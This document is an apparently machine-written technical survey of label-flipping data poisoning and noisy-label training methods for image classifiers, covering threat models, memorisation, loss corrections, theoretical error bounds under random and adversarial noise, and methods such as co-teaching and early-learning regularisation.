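# Learning from flipped labels: how well noisy-label methods protect a model trained on poisoned data

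## Wrong labels, poisoned labels and how the damage is measured

Supervised classification is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort inputs into categories from labeled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model, called a classifier, can then categorize new photographs. Developers run it on a separate test set and measure the share of answers it gets right. If the test labels are correct and the test images are unaltered, that share is the model's clean accuracy.

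This procedure doesn't check the training labels, so a wrong label counts as much as a right one. The share of training examples with a wrong label is called the noise rate, written η. Wrong labels mostly get into a dataset by accident, but an attacker can also put them there. Data poisoning is tampering with training data in order to change the model, and label flipping is the kind that alters only the labels. How much harm a given noise rate does depends heavily on who chose the wrong labels and which examples have them.

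Noisy-label methods are training procedures meant to reach high clean accuracy even when some of the labels are wrong. Many such methods exist, and most were designed with accidental errors in mind. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), a standard method of that period, is motivated by the errors that come with cheap sources of labels, such as search-engine queries, social media tags, machine-generated labels and a single annotator per image. The paper does not discuss attackers. Such a method can therefore be expected to work against poisoning only to the extent that the attacker's wrong labels resemble accidental ones.

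### Who can flip a label, and to what end

An attacker who flips labels needs some control over the labelling, but none over the images, the training code or the finished model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists label control as a separate capability in its taxonomy of attacks and distinguishes it from "clean-label" poisoning, where the attacker can alter only the inputs.

Several kinds of people can flip labels on purpose. Crowd workers, whom companies hire by the task through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, produce many of the labels in use, and a worker who answers wrongly on purpose is hard to tell from a careless one. Companies also buy data from outside firms, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists these third-party vendors among the sources of poisoned data. A labelling service can do more damage than a single crowd worker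 because it sees every example and can choose which ones to mislabel.

Labels can also come from a machine, since developers often use a trained "teacher" model to label data for a new one. The teacher's mistakes are systematic, so its labels can be wrong more than half the time on some parts of the data, as Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Someone who had tampered with the teacher could presumably produce the same pattern deliberately. Ordinary users can flip labels too. A mail filter that retrains on spam reports takes its labels from its users, so a group that reports a legitimate newsletter as spam is flipping labels. In a 2008 attack on the SpamBayes filter, described by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the spam labels were correct, but the attackers had filled the messages with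 words from legitimate mail. In federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, each participant fully controls its own labels.

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning in two ways. Under noise, the examples open to corruption are selected at random, with no preset limit on their number. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a limit fixed in advance.

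Attackers use that budget for different aims. The crudest is to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is useless. NIST notes that label flipping may need a large share of the training set for this, and that the damage usually shows in the standard performance metrics. The damage also depends on the victim's choice of model. When *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) applied label flipping to MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy at 20 percent poisoning. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one point at every level up to 20 percent.

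A second aim is to make the model misclassify particular inputs while still working on everything else. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) sets this up as a game. The victim collects correctly labelled data, the attacker flips some of the labels, and the victim trains a model on the result. The attacker wins if the model gives one test point, specified beforehand, the attacker's chosen label, whatever the model's overall accuracy. In the federated version that *GShield* (2025) considers, malicious participants relabel all their examples of one class as another, so that the shared model makes the same mistake without getting much worse in general. According to NIST, flipping labels works so well for this purpose that researchers mostly study the harder case in which the attacker has no control over labels.

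The remaining aim is a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Most backdoor attacks also plant the trigger in the training images, but *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies only labels. For both backdoors and targeted attacks, the right measure is the attack success rate rather than clean accuracy. This rate is the share of the attacker's target inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

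### Random, instance-dependent and optimised flips

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 30 of which show hairless cats.

Random flipping changes each label with probability 0.2, regardless of what the picture shows. With more than two classes, the wrong label must also be chosen. The flips are symmetric if every wrong class is equally likely, and asymmetric if some classes turn into particular others. In Li and colleagues' asymmetric flips, deer become horses, and cats and dogs swap labels.

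With instance-dependent noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends on the example. Annotators might mislabel a blurred photo of a Pomeranian as a cat 40% of the time, but hardly ever make that mistake with a sharp photo of a Labrador. Diochnos gives the usual explanation that examples near the boundary between two classes look alike and are hard for any person or machine to label.

Optimised flips are those an attacker selects to do the most damage for a given number of changes. An attacker who wants hairless cats to be classified as dogs can relabel 16 of the 30. This changes only 1.6 percent of the dataset but makes most of the evidence about hairless cats wrong. Random flips at a rate of 20 percent would spoil about six of the 30, and the chance that they spoil 16 or more is roughly one in 19,000. The smaller noise rate therefore does more harm to hairless cats. Real attackers do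 not usually have such an obvious cluster to target, so they treat the choice as a nested optimisation problem, in which the inner problem is to train a model on the altered data and the outer problem is to find the alterations that make that model perform worst. Solving it may require full knowledge of the victim's model and data, so attackers often work on a substitute model and hope that the result carries over.

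### Memorisation

Many noisy-label methods depend on how large neural networks fit wrong labels. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that standard deep networks can fit an entire training set even when its labels are random. In the same year Arpit and colleagues found that networks first learn simple patterns that hold across many examples and fit the contradictory labels later. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces much of the later work on noisy labels to these two findings.

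The network fits the correct labels first because, early in training, thousands of correctly labelled examples push its parameters in much the same direction, while random wrong labels push in scattered directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the correct examples, nearly all the remaining error comes from the wrong labels. A network with parameters to spare can then fit these one by one, which is called memorisation.

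Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked memorisation on MNIST in a small network of about 670,000 parameters. They gave 20 percent of the 60,000 training images a wrong label, chosen evenly from the nine wrong digits, and averaged the results over ten runs. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the network still predicted the true digit for 96.3 percent of the mislabelled images. It reproduced half of the wrong labels by about epoch 18 and 97.9 percent of them by epoch 200. Clean accuracy peaked at 97.3 percent around epoch 5 or 6, before memorisation had really begun, and ended at 85.5 percent. When all the labels were correct, the same network peaked at 98.6 percent and ended at 98.5 percent, so long training alone does not explain the drop.

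Small-loss selection uses this order as a filter. It treats the examples that the model fits easily early in training as correctly labelled and the rest as suspect, judging fit by the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. The filter works only while wrong labels are hard to fit, and that condition can fail without an attacker. Li and colleagues found that under asymmetric noise the network quickly fitted the wrong labels during the opening epochs, with high confidence, until most examples had a loss near zero and the correct and wrong labels could no longer be told apart. They had to add a penalty on confident predictions. If every mislabelled deer is labelled "horse", the wrong labels form a pattern, which networks learn early, and an attacker can create such a pattern deliberately.

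Models do not always learn the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025) did find this order in models trained on addition with some wrong sums. Given a training example that put 3012 + 2473 at 7143, the models first learned to answer 5485, which is correct, and learned the wrong answer only later. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also on arithmetic, found that models fitted the wrong labels first under full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. A small network on MNIST behaved similarly. Developers normally train on small batches, so this result matters more for the explanation than for everyday practice. The related advice to stop training before memorisation sets in also has exceptions. In experiments with pictures of cats and dogs, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found that some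 deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised all the random labels.

### What a reported noise rate and a reported accuracy mean

Experimenters create symmetric noise in two ways. Some replace the chosen labels with a class drawn from the wrong ones only. Others draw from all the classes, in which case the new label is sometimes the true one and the example stays correct. With N classes, a nominal rate ρ then produces an actual noise rate of

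η = ρ (N − 1) / N.

A nominal noise rate of 20 percent therefore means 18 percent wrong labels on ten classes and 19.8 percent on a hundred. The difference is largest on two classes. The cat-and-dog experiment just mentioned gave random labels to 1,400 of the 7,000 pictures in one of its datasets, a nominal rate of 20 percent. About half of those labels will have been right by chance, so the actual rate was near 10 percent.

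The choice of convention matters little at low noise rates, but at high rates it can change how a method is judged. Li and colleagues tested their method under both conventions on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. At a nominal 20 percent, accuracy is 96.1 percent under one and 96.2 percent under the other. At a nominal 80 percent, it is 93.2 percent if the redrawn label may be the true one and 79.8 percent if it may not. Most of that gap arises because the first convention makes only 72 percent of the labels wrong, while the second makes 80 percent wrong. When the nominal rate under the first convention rises to 90 percent, 81 percent of the labels are wrong and accuracy drops to 76.0 percent, close to the 79.8 percent under the second.

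Accuracy is also reported in two ways. "Best" accuracy is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. "Last" accuracy is the test accuracy at the end of training, which Li and colleagues average over the final ten epochs. The two can differ widely because of memorisation, as the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes show. Every redrawn label in these runs was wrong, so the nominal and actual rates are the same.

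| Wrong labels | Best clean accuracy | Clean accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

The best accuracy with 80 percent wrong labels is slightly higher than the final accuracy with 20 percent, so comparing one paper's best figure with another's final figure can be misleading. The gap between best and final accuracy is smaller on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training there with a nominal 20 percent wrong labels reaches 86.8 percent at its best and ends at 82.7 percent, and a good noisy-label method nearly eliminates the gap.

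For poisoning, the "last" figure is safer to rely on than the "best" one, because picking the best epoch requires test data with correct labels. A defender with plenty of such data would be at less risk from poisoning anyway. If the defender instead holds back part of the training set to pick the epoch, that part will contain flipped labels too. This does limited harm if the flips are random, because in the two-class case random flips don't change the expected ranking of models, as Diochnos explains. There is no such guarantee when an attacker chooses the flips.

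A rate of about 20 percent is a useful reference point because research on accidental noise and research on poisoning overlap there. Studies of accidental noise treat it as mild. Li and colleagues test symmetric noise at 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent, and Baygorrea and Gomes also start at 20 in their noisy MNIST runs with evenly spread wrong labels. But an attacker would have to flip 10,000 labels in a training set of 50,000 to reach that rate, which is a lot. The label-only attacker in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* has a budget of 1,500, or 3 percent, and NIST mentions an intrusion detector whose designers assumed that poisoned examples would stay below 2 percent. Whether an attacker could reach 20 percent depends on their position. A single crowd worker among hundreds could not, but a firm that labels the whole dataset or a compromised teacher model could go well past it.

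## What can be proved about tolerable noise rates

A learner sees only the recorded labels, so it can measure only how often a classifier disagrees with them. Proofs about label noise therefore start by relating this noisy error to the true error, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong. When labels are flipped at random, the relation is linear and the guarantees are strong, but the guarantees weaken quickly once an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

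### Why random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers

Take two classes and flip each label independently with the same probability η. Theorists call this random classification noise, a model that Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988. Let R be a classifier's true error. On a fresh noisy example, the classifier can disagree with the recorded label in two ways. Either it is wrong and the label is intact, with probability R(1 − η), or it is right and the label has flipped, with probability (1 − R)η. Adding the two gives

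noisy error = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

The first term, η, is the same for every classifier. The second grows with R as long as η is below one half, so a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected noisy error. Diochnos notes that this holds even if none of the classifiers compared is perfect.

Flipped labels shrink the measured differences between classifiers' error rates. At η = 0.2, classifiers with true errors of 5 and 10 percent have noisy errors of 23 and 26 percent, so a gap of five points becomes three. The uncertainty in a measured error rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.36, or 2.8, times the data. At η = 0.4 the factor is 25, and at η = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

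The same reasoning yields a guarantee for learning. In this theory the standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation, which picks, from a fixed set of candidate classifiers, one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Suppose that there are H candidates, that one of them is perfect, and that the learner knows some upper bound η_b on the noise rate, itself below one half. Angluin and Laird proved that

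m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η_b)²]

training examples are then enough to bring the true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Guarantees of this form go by the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The proof takes enough examples to measure every candidate's noisy error to within ε(1 − 2η)/2, which is half the distance between the perfect candidate and one with true error ε. No candidate that bad can then come out ahead.

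With about two million candidates and both ε and δ at 5 percent, the formula requires about 14,600 examples when η_b is zero, 40,500 when it is 0.2 and 365,000 when it is 0.4. Random flips increase the number of examples needed, but they don't limit the accuracy that learning can reach.

The learner can also find the bound η_b from the data, because a perfect classifier disagrees with noisy labels at exactly the rate η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, and stops when some candidate classifier's measured disagreement is clearly below the current guess. If the true rate is 0.2, the procedure will typically reject 1/4, which requires a disagreement under 12.5 percent, and accept 3/8, which requires one under 31.25 percent. That bound is safe, but using it in the formula raises the required sample to 16 times the noiseless size, compared with 2.8 times for the true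 rate.

More classes make symmetric flips easier to tolerate. With C classes, the factor 1 − 2η becomes 1 − ηC/(C − 1), which is 0.78 for ten classes at η = 0.2 and reaches zero only at η = 0.9. Labels in ten-class experiments can therefore still carry some information about the true class at a noise rate of 80 percent.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fit deep networks badly. The first is that the learner can find the candidate with the fewest disagreements, which may be computationally infeasible. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is NP-hard even for rules of the form "all of these features are present". Networks are trained on a smooth loss, for which the identity above may not hold. The second assumption is that the set of candidates is small relative to the sample. A network that can memorise its wrong labels breaks this assumption, because its disagreement with the training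 labels is a poor guide to its disagreement on fresh examples.

### Correcting the loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If the noise rate is known, it is possible to change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave such a correction for two classes. Write ℓ(y) for the loss against the recorded label and ℓ(−y) for the loss against the opposite one. When both classes flip at the same rate, the corrected loss is

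[(1 − η) ℓ(y) − η ℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2η).

To check it, suppose the true label is y. The learner sees y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η. Averaging over these two cases cancels the ℓ(−y) terms and leaves ℓ(y) with coefficient [(1 − η)² − η²]/(1 − 2η), which equals one. The expected corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on correct ones. If the two classes flip at different rates, the denominator becomes one minus the sum of the rates.

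At η = 0.2, the corrected loss is 4/3 of the loss against the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss against the opposite label. If the loss is a simple count of mistakes, the corrected value is −1/3 when the prediction agrees with the recorded label and 4/3 when it disagrees, instead of 0 and 1. These values are 1.67 times as far apart, so their average fluctuates 1.67 times as much. The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information, so the learner again needs 2.8 times the data to offset the larger fluctuations.

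With cross-entropy, the loss against the opposite label grows without limit as a model becomes certain of the recorded label, and the minus sign makes the corrected loss fall without limit. A network that can memorise its training set can therefore keep lowering its corrected loss by becoming more confident in every label, right or wrong. In the journal version of their work, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) showed that the corrected problem can be solved efficiently if the loss meets a symmetry condition. They also proved that some existing methods, such as weighted logistic regression, tolerate this kind of noise.

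With more than two classes, the flip rates form a transition matrix, in which each row gives the probabilities that an example of one true class ends up under each label. One correction multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of this matrix, which generalises the two-class formula. Another applies the matrix to the model's predictions. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, labels flip 20 percent of the time, and the model gives a photo a 90 percent chance of showing a cat. The chance that the recorded label is "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, and training compares this figure with the recorded label. Even if the model gives "cat" a probability of 100 percent, the corrected prediction gives a "dog" label a probability of 20 percent. The loss from a wrong label is therefore at most −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, and memorising that label gains little. The same idea applies to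 preference pairs, the labelled comparisons between two responses that developers use to train language models.

All of this depends on having the right rates. If the true rate is η and the learner assumes a different rate, a, the expected corrected loss is

[(1 − η − a) ℓ(y) + (η − a) ℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2a),

where y is now the true label. With a true rate of 0.2 and an assumed rate of 0.1, this is 0.875 ℓ(y) + 0.125 ℓ(−y), as though 12.5 percent of the labels were still wrong. With an assumed rate of 0.3, the second coefficient is −0.25, so the loss rewards overconfidence even with unlimited data.

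Mistaking which class flips is worse, because it can change the model's answers. Suppose 40 percent of cats are labeled "dog" and no dogs are labeled "cat". Among blurred photos of which 70 percent show cats, 42 percent will be labeled "cat". A learner with the correct flip rates divides 0.42 by 0.6 and recovers the 70 percent. A learner that assumes both classes flip at 20 percent computes (0.42 − 0.2)/0.6, or 37 percent, and answers "dog".

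Estimating the matrix is itself a research problem. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) notes that a large estimation error can significantly reduce accuracy, and that most estimators assume good features such as anchor points, which are examples that almost certainly belong to one class. The labels on these examples show how often that class is flipped. A poisoner can mislabel the anchor points, but may not need to. Suppose half of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier example show cats. An attacker who relabels 16 of the 30 hairless cats as dogs creates a cat-to-dog rate of 3.2 percent across all cats and 53 percent among hairless ones. A perfectly accurate class-level matrix contains only the 3.2 percent rate, and correcting for that leaves the hairless cats mislabelled.

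Newer methods can also depend on the noise rate. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) lets training reduce the weight of examples that the model fits badly, within a fixed allowance. It proves that the correct labels are the only solution when the flip probability r is the same for every input, no wrong label is as likely as the right one, and the allowance matches r exactly. In one version the matching allowance is −ln(1 − r), or 0.22 at r = 0.2, which is just enough to discard a fifth of the examples and scale up the rest. A smaller allowance can't remove all the wrong labels, and a larger one leaves room to discard correct ones too. The paper mentions poisoning as a motivation, but an attacker who concentrates flips on certain inputs violates the condition that r is the same for every input.

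### Losses that don't need the noise rate

Some losses tolerate symmetric flips without any correction. The requirement, which Ghosh and colleagues formulated for two classes in 2015 and for many in 2017, is that the losses against all C possible labels add up to the same constant K, whatever the model predicts. Suppose the true label is y and L(y) is the loss against it. The expected loss under symmetric flips at rate η is then

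(1 − η) L(y) + [η/(C − 1)] [K − L(y)] = ηK/(C − 1) + [1 − ηC/(C − 1)] L(y).

As in the noisy-error identity, the expected noisy loss is a constant plus a scaled-down version of the expected clean loss. Counting mistakes, for example, meets the condition because a prediction is wrong against all labels but one. As long as η is below (C − 1)/C, minimising the expected noisy loss also minimises the expected clean loss, and training doesn't require the value of η.

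Cross-entropy fails the condition. With two classes, its values for the two labels add up to 1.4 when the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, and to 4.6 when it gives one of them 0.99. Mean absolute error meets the condition. For classification, it amounts to one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so its values across all C classes always add up to C − 1.

Cross-entropy and mean absolute error differ in how strongly each example affects training. If p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, the gradient on that label's score is proportional in size to 1 − p under cross-entropy and to p(1 − p) under mean absolute error. When p is 0.01, these values are 0.99 and 0.0099. Mean absolute error therefore limits the effect of a wrong label with a low p, but it gives just as little weight to a correctly labelled picture of an unusual cat, which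 may also start with a low p. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reviews literature in which networks trained with mean absolute error learn slowly and tend to underfit, and cross-entropy often gives better clean accuracy.

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018, is a compromise:

L = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

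This loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals mean absolute error at q = 1. The pull is p^q (1 − p), so at q = 0.5 a label that the model gives a probability of 1 percent has a tenth of the pull it would have under cross-entropy. However, the symmetry condition no longer holds exactly for q below 1.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues found a way to keep the condition. They proved that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. To get the symmetric part, one subtracts the loss's average over all possible labels:

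L_sym(y) = L(y) − (1/C) Σ L(k), summed over all classes k.

The values of L_sym over all labels add up to zero by construction. Applying the operation to cross-entropy leaves the average of the model's raw scores minus the score for the recorded label. This "multi-class unhinged loss" is linear in the scores, so its gradient with respect to the scores has the same size for every example throughout training, however well the model already fits that example. Correct labels keep outweighing the wrong ones because there are more of them. Mean absolute error instead tolerates noise by shrinking the gradients of badly fitted examples.

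The unhinged loss is also the only nontrivial convex option, provided that the loss treats all classes alike and never rises with the recorded label's score. If the losses for all the possible labels add up to a constant, each one equals that constant minus the others. A convex loss would then also have to be concave, and only linear functions are both. But the unhinged loss has no lower limit, so the scores can grow indefinitely unless they are restrained by something such as normalisation. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore proposed two families of loss that run between the unhinged loss and mean absolute error, and they report results competitive with earlier robust losses on standard image benchmarks.

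These guarantees concern the expected loss over unlimited data, so they don't rule out memorisation on a finite training set. They are also strongest for symmetric flips. Ghosh and colleagues' extension to flip rates that differ between classes needs further assumptions, including that the best classifier has zero true loss.

### When an adversary picks the positions

The noisy-error identity uses the same η for every input. In Massart noise, a standard model of instance-dependent errors, each input x has its own flip probability η(x), which stays below some bound η_b under one half. A mistake on x then adds only 1 − 2η(x) to the noisy error, so mistakes in noisier regions count for less, and the ranking of classifiers can change. Suppose classifier A errs on 5 percent of inputs, all in a region with 40 percent flips, and classifier B errs on 2 percent, all where the labels are clean. A's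 mistakes add one percentage point to its noisy error and B's add two, so A has the lower noisy error even though it makes more mistakes. A perfect classifier still has the lowest noisy error, because every mistake adds to it. If the candidates include a perfect classifier, empirical risk minimisation finds it or something close to it, given enough data.

An adversary who acts only at random positions doesn't change this conclusion. In malicious classification noise, the adversary gets access to each example independently with probability η and chooses whether to flip its label. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that the sample size sufficient for random flips is sufficient here too. The argument starts from a sample in which the adversary has flipped every label it could, which is the same as random noise. If the adversary restores one of those labels, the perfect classifier has one fewer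 disagreement with the sample, while a rival classifier has either one fewer or one more. The perfect classifier's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two, so the adversary can do no better than to flip every label it can. Like the theorem for random flips, this one assumes two classes, a finite set of candidates that includes a perfect one, and a known bound on the noise rate.

Choosing which labels to flip gives an adversary much more power, as Diochnos shows with an example. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the correct class depends only on how many ones a string contains. The learner can choose any rule of this kind. Empirical risk minimisation is easy here, since the learner groups the training strings by their number of ones and takes a majority vote on the labels in each group. A poisoner can reverse any group's result by flipping just over half of its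 labels.

With n = 100, strings that contain exactly 50 ones make up 8.0 percent of the data. Flipping slightly more than half of their labels uses about 4 percent of all labels and makes the learned rule wrong on all of them. Strings with 48 to 52 ones make up 38.3 percent, so a poisoner with a budget of 20 percent can reverse the rule on all five groups and force an error of 38.3 percent. Random flips at the same rate have almost no effect. In a training set of 10,000 strings, about 800 have exactly 50 ones. Random noise flips around 160 of their labels, but reversing the rule on this group would take at least 400 flips.

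Diochnos states the result for a general error target ε. If n and the sample are large enough, a budget just above ε/2 can push the error to ε or more. He calls this catastrophic because the learner misses its target however much data it collects. But the error is only about twice the budget, and for empirical risk minimisation it can't be much more than that.

### How much error chosen flips can force

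To see why twice the budget is the limit, suppose a perfect classifier is among the candidates and an attacker flips a fraction η of the training labels. The perfect classifier disagrees with exactly those labels. Empirical risk minimisation selects the candidate with the fewest disagreements, so the selected classifier disagrees with at most a fraction η of the labels. Wherever the two classifiers differ, at least one must disagree with the recorded label, so they differ on at most 2η of the training set. If the training set is large enough to represent fresh data, the selected classifier's true error is at most 2η plus a small remainder. Ignoring the remainder, the bound is 40 percent at η = 0.2 and 50 percent at η = 0.25, which is the error rate of random guessing between two classes.

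In the other direction, an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can force an error of at least η on any learner. Suppose two candidate rules give different answers on a share 2η of the inputs, and either could be the true one. The attacker flips half of the labels in that region, which is a share η of all labels. The region's labels are then evenly split whichever rule is true, so the training data look the same in both cases. At each input in the region, the learner's answer contradicts one rule or the other, so its errors against the two rules add up to at least 2η, and its error against one of them is at least η. The argument requires a class rich enough to contain two such rules, which must differ on 40 percent of inputs if η is 0.2.

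At a noise rate η of 20 percent, the worst-case error thus lies between 20 percent, which no learner can avoid, and 40 percent, which empirical risk minimisation won't exceed by much. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closed this gap by allowing the classifier to answer at random on some inputs. When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, the best possible error is η for such classifiers and 2η for those that always give the same answer to the same input.

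The higher figure, 2η, requires an unusual dataset in which the two rules differ on a single input that makes up 2η of the data. A fixed classifier that gets this input wrong is wrong every time it appears, whereas a random answer is wrong only half the time. Blanc calls such an input a heavy point and shows that, without heavy points, a randomised classifier can be turned into a fixed one with about the same error. No single photograph makes up 40 percent of an ordinary image collection, so a fixed classifier could in principle get close to η there. But Blanc's learner, unlike ordinary training, solves a series of reweighted problems, each by empirical risk minimisation, and combines the solutions through majority votes.

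### Changing the inputs as well

Most of the older theory of adversarial noise lets the adversary change the inputs as well as the labels. In malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary again controls only randomly selected examples, but can replace both their inputs and their labels. Kearns and Li proved that the error can then be as high as η/(1 − η), which is 25 percent at η = 0.2.

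Diochnos's proof uses only two inputs, u and v. Two candidate rules agree on u and differ on v, and v makes up a quarter of the clean data. With probability η, the adversary can replace an example, and it always inserts v with the wrong label. At η = 0.2, untouched copies of v make up 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent, of what the learner sees, and the inserted copies make up another 20 percent. The labels on v are evenly split whichever rule is true, so the learner can't tell the rules apart, and choosing the wrong one misclassifies 25 percent of the clean data.

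If the target error is ε, no learner can guarantee it once the malicious noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), no matter how many examples it has. Below that threshold, the number of examples needed grows steeply as the noise rate approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a lower bound on this number that includes a term ε/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the threshold, so halving the gap quadruples that term.

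An adversary that can change only labels, and only at random positions, does no harm in the long run, because the wrong labels stay spread out in proportion to the data. If it can also replace inputs, it can gather its wrong labels in one place. Choosing the positions also allows this, and is more powerful because it removes correct labels from the region under attack. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the model that combines both powers, in which the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The label-only version, called nasty classification noise, is the closest match to label flipping by an attacker.

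The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee with unlimited data when one of the candidate classifiers is perfect and η = 0.2. For Massart noise, 0.2 is the highest flip rate of any input.

| Noise model | Who picks the examples | What can change | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | Label | 0% | 0% |
| Massart noise | Chance, at rates that vary by input | Label | 0% | 0% |
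| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Label, if the adversary wishes | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Input and label | 25% | 12.5% |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary | Label | 40% | 20% |
| Nasty noise | Adversary | Input and label | 40% | 30% |

Blanc also proved that the last figure drops to 20 percent if the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs. A large set of trustworthy unlabelled examples has the same effect.

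The table leaves out computing time, which can matter more than the error formulas. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a fast learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise for every input distribution can be converted into a fast learner with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Putting in 25 percent at η = 0.2 gives 40 percent, as in the table. For a single known distribution, the gap can be much larger. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems that a fast algorithm can learn well despite malicious noise, but on which no fast algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy under a nasty noise rate 100 times smaller.

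### Why the bounds don't predict a network's accuracy

The lower bounds describe the worst combination of data, true rule and attack. The attacker needs a rival rule that differs from the true one over a large region and that the learner cannot distinguish from it using the poisoned data. In the bit-string example, every group of strings could have either answer, so the labels of neighbouring groups don't help to predict it. With photographs, a network that has learned from thousands of correctly labelled cats will tend to classify similar cats the same way. Reversing its answer on 40 percent of all images by flipping only 20 percent of the training labels could therefore be much harder than the formula implies. A real attacker may also lack the full view of the dataset that the nasty models assume.

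The upper bounds, by contrast, may understate a network's error. The 2η argument requires the training set to represent fresh data for every candidate classifier, which fails for a network that can fit any labelling. If the network memorises all the poisoned labels, it differs from the perfect classifier on exactly a fraction η of the training examples, but the argument then implies nothing about new ones. Memorisation causes a similar gap between theory and practice under random flips. The error can in theory approach zero with enough data, but the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes became less accurate as it memorised its wrong labels.

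Even where a bound applies, it limits only the average error over all inputs. The attack on hairless cats has a noise rate of 1.6 percent, for which the 2η bound allows an error of 3.2 percent. These cats make up 3 percent of the collection, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and stay within the bound. Protecting a particular input requires a certificate, which is a proof about that individual prediction.

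## Experiments with random flips

To measure how accurate real networks are, researchers take a dataset whose labels they trust, flip a chosen share of the labels at random, train on the result and test on unaltered images. They mostly use CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 500 in each of a hundred. The methods that do best in these tests use the network's own predictions to work out which labels are wrong, and most of them rely on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones.

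### How the main methods train

When a single network does all the small-loss selection, it trains on any wrong label that gets into the trusted set. It then fits that label better, so the label's loss is even smaller in the next round. Li and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, counters it by training two networks side by side. In each batch, each network trains only on the examples with the smallest losses under the other. The networks start from different random parameters, so they make somewhat different mistakes, and a wrong label that one has begun to fit may still have a large loss under the other.

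Co-teaching uses the whole batch at first, when neither network has memorised anything, and gradually reduces the share it keeps to 1 − η, where η is the noise rate, so the developer has to supply an estimate of η. With batches of 128 examples and a noise rate of 20 percent, it ends up training on about 102 examples per batch. The method also discards images along with their labels, although a photo of a cat can still be useful when its label is wrong.

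Early-learning regularisation (ELR), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps every example but penalises predictions that drift away from the network's earlier ones. For each training image, it stores a running average t of the network's past predictions. If p is the current prediction, the loss becomes

cross-entropy + λ ln(1 − p·t),

where p·t is the sum, over all classes, of the two probabilities multiplied together. The extra term falls as p comes to agree with t.

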